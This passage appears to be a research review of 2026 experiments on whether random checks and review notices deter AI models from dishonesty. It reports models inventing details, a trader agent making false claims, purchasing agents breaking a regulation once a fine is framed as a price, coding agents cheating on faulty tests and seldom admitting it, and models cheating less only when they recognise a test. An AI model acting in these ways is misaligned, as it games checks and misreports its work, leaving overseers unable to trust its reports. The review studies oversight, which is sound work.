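These runs measure the quality of answers, which is only loosely related to honesty. In a separate test that comes closer to measuring honesty, Wang and colleagues asked their models about some 300 studies, laws, novels and other things that do not exist. The Qwen model invented details in 83% of cases before it was trained against the Qwen reward model without checks, and in 97% afterwards. That reward model scored invented details above an honest admission of uncertainty, while the gold reward scored them well below it.

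Checks would therefore have penalised the inventions, and might have reduced them. But Wang and colleagues did not test the models they had trained with checks on these questions. A model can also stop inventing things without becoming more useful. With a reward model built on Llama, the same Qwen model invented details in only 17% of cases but left 67% of ordinary factual questions unanswered.

### A trader and a risk manager

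Experiments with prompts can vary the terms of a check without any training. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) set up a negotiation between two GPT-4.1 agents. A trader proposes a financial position, and a risk manager accepts or rejects it. Only the trader knows whether the position is a hedge or a speculation and how much risk it carries. The trader can attach claims about its intent, the position's risk and exposure to price changes, and its own confidence. These claims go in fixed fields, so a program can compare each one with the truth.

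The risk manager checks some or all of the four claims with probability q, and rejects the proposal if any checked claim fails. Otherwise, it reads the claims without checking them, and rejects any borderline proposal that omits them. The trader gains V from an approval and loses L if a check exposes a breach.

The claims were very useful for borderline proposals, all of which were in fact within the limits. With claims, the risk manager approved more than 96% of these proposals at every checking probability. Without claims, it approved about 9% when it never checked and none when it always did. At a checking probability of 0.3, the two agents' combined payoff was 1.61 with claims and 0.13 without. Much of this gap is due to the rule that rejects borderline proposals made without a claim.

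Bańka and Chudziak then varied the trader's incentives, keeping q at 0.3. The third column gives the checking probability that the deterrence condition requires if we ignore the small cost of writing the claims. A bad approval is an accepted proposal that breaks the limits.

| Gain V | Loss L | Probability needed | Failed checks | Bad approvals | Borderline proposals approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
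| 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 20% | 0.2% | 97% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 20% | 0.4% | 99% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.20 | 17% | 0.0% | 96% |

Bad approvals fall as the penalty grows relative to the gain, and Bańka and Chudziak conclude that the threat of checks disciplines the trader. But the differences amount to a few approvals in a thousand. In the first two rows, a checking probability of 0.3 is too low to stop a trader that maximises its payoff from lying, yet bad approvals were still rare. With the first row's incentives, they stayed below 1% even when the risk manager never checked.

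The fixed acceptance rule is a more likely explanation. If a trader truthfully reports that its position breaks a limit, the risk manager can reject the position without a check. Bad approvals therefore stay rare as long as the trader usually tells the truth, whatever its reasons.

The failed checks support the same conclusion. Suppose that the 20% of checks that failed had all caught proposals that falsely claimed to be within the limits. The same proportion of the unchecked 70% of proposals would have made that false claim, and the risk manager would have accepted them. At least 15% of approvals would then have been bad, but the table shows 0.2% or 0.4%. Most of the failures therefore probably had another cause, such as proposals whose own claims showed a breach.

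Checking fewer claims also made little difference to the rate of bad approvals, which was 0.6% with one claim checked, 1.2% with two and 1.0% with all four. Bańka and Chudziak take this as a sign that a single random check deters about as well as a full one. But none of the single-claim checks failed, while 26% of full checks did. If the trader behaved the same way in both cases, a check of one of the four claims at random should have failed at least a quarter as often, or 6.5% of the time. Perhaps single-claim checks missed contradictions that show up only when the program compares two claims.

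Bańka and Chudziak also write that the trader exploits the lack of checks when V is 2 and L is 1, but their tables give no figure for that case. A sharper test would be to give the trader only proposals that break the limits, keep the acceptance rule fixed, and raise q from 0 to above 0.67. If the trader responds to incentives, its false claims should drop off as q nears 0.67.

### When a weak threat is worse than none

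Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, told models how likely enforcement was, in words rather than numbers. Each of 12 models acted as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required it to use suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and an uncertified one charged $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400.

Some prompts mentioned no penalty. Others described an audit as unlikely, possible or likely, with fines of $2,400, $4,800 and $7,200. A company that cared only about money would break the rule if no penalty was mentioned. It would also break it under the smallest fine, which only cancels out the saving, and only if an audit happens.

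When the prompt stated the regulation as a firm requirement with no penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time. After the unlikely audit and small fine were added, five of those ten stayed at 100%, but Gemini 3 Flash fell to 34% and Gemma 4 31B to 48%. Gemini 3 Flash returned to 100% under the largest fine. When the prompt only mentioned that a regulation existed, adding the same audit and fine reduced compliance in half of the models, including Kimi K2.5, which fell from 93% to 40%.

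Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres that started to fine parents for late pickups. More parents came late, apparently because they saw the fine as a price. The deterrence condition cannot account for this effect because it assumes that an agent already breaks any rule when doing so is profitable. A model that follows a rule because it is in the prompt may stop following it once the prompt gives the model a calculation to do.

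This complicates the earlier advice to announce how often checks happen. An overseer that tells an honest model it will check 2% of claims, with a small penalty, might get less honesty than one that only asks for the truth. But the odds and the fines changed together in this experiment, so either could have caused the drop. The experiment also measured which purchase the model recommended, not whether its statements were honest. Most of the violations were open, and in 96% of them the model mentioned the regulation that its recommendation would break.

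Models can also misjudge how much they can get away with. Zhang and colleagues' models responded closely to payoffs when given a list of them, but did much worse when they had to work out the payoffs from the rule. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), a model acts as an online merchant whose reputation suffers when complaints exceed a tolerance. When told to exploit this tolerance, the model invented far too much and its reputation collapsed. It harmed its customers much more than a liar that calculated perfectly would have. An overseer that plans only for such liars may therefore underestimate the harm.

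### Telling a model that somebody will look

Several experiments announce a review without stating its odds or any penalty. *Truthgate* gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 coding tasks with a faulty test that no correct program could pass, so every pass was a cheat. Sonnet cheated on 22 of 60 tasks. Adding a sentence about an AI reviewer reduced this to 8. A sentence about a human reviewer reduced it to 6, and so did "This session is recorded." An instruction not to special-case the tests, which mentioned no observer, reduced it to 1.

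The notices did not lead Sonnet to hide its cheating. In a follow-up, the model also had a tool that the prompt falsely described as unrecorded. Sonnet cheated on four of 60 tasks and never used that tool to write the cheat.

Ozer and Nti (2026) ran a similar test on seven models in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*. In half the sessions, the prompt said that a human auditor would review every file change.

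| Model | Cheated without the notice | Cheated with the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% |

For the five models in the original plan, the overall effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Kimi and Gemini were added later. The results differ so much between models that an overseer can't assume a notice will work on a model it has not tested.

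Under a clearer instruction, the specification took priority over a contradictory test, and the model was allowed to leave the test failing and report the conflict. None of the seven models cheated in any of the 280 sessions with this instruction. It may have removed doubt about what the user wanted, in which case some of the earlier "cheating" was a misunderstanding. It also gave the model an acceptable way to admit failure, much as a reward for admissions does in the theory.

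Models also varied in how often they admitted cheating. In *Truthgate*, models explained all 55 of their cheats when the overseer asked for a final report, but without that request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their 52. Ozer and Nti's agents always wrote a report, yet the three models that cheated in the original plan clearly explained the conflict in only 27% of cheating sessions. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), five frontier models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) all cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked. Asking takes little enough effort to be worth doing, but the overseer may still need to check the answer.

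### Models that recognise a check

More capable models may respond to signs of a test in ways that make experiments misleading. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of attempts without the line and 53% with it. Its successor, Fable 5.2, cheated in 34% without the line and 7% with it. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with flaws in its scoring. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

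If the result holds, telling such a model about checks could effectively deter it from cheating. But an overseer that measured cheating only when the model expected a test would see 7% and miss the 34%. The experiments with notices share this weakness, because they show only how a model behaves just after reading about a review, in sessions where being caught has no consequences for it. A model that met the same notice on thousands of real tasks, and could learn that checks rarely followed, might come to ignore it.

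Training results depend less on what the model knows. Rare fines add noise because each batch contains few fined answers, so the noise should affect large models too, although larger batches would reduce it. A batch ten times the size of Wang and colleagues' would contain about ten fined answers at a 2% checking rate, as many as theirs did at 20%.

Their models have 1 to 2 billion parameters, so we cannot tell from them whether a capable model would behave the same way outside training. Such a model might learn that false claims bring fines in training, but recognise that a real user cannot check them. Choosing which claims to check at random does not hide from the model whether it is in training. An overseer also cannot rely on reading the model's reasoning to find out whether it is making this distinction. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several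 properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

One could test for this by training a capable model under random checks, then giving it similar work that it has good reason to believe nobody will check, and secretly checking all of it.
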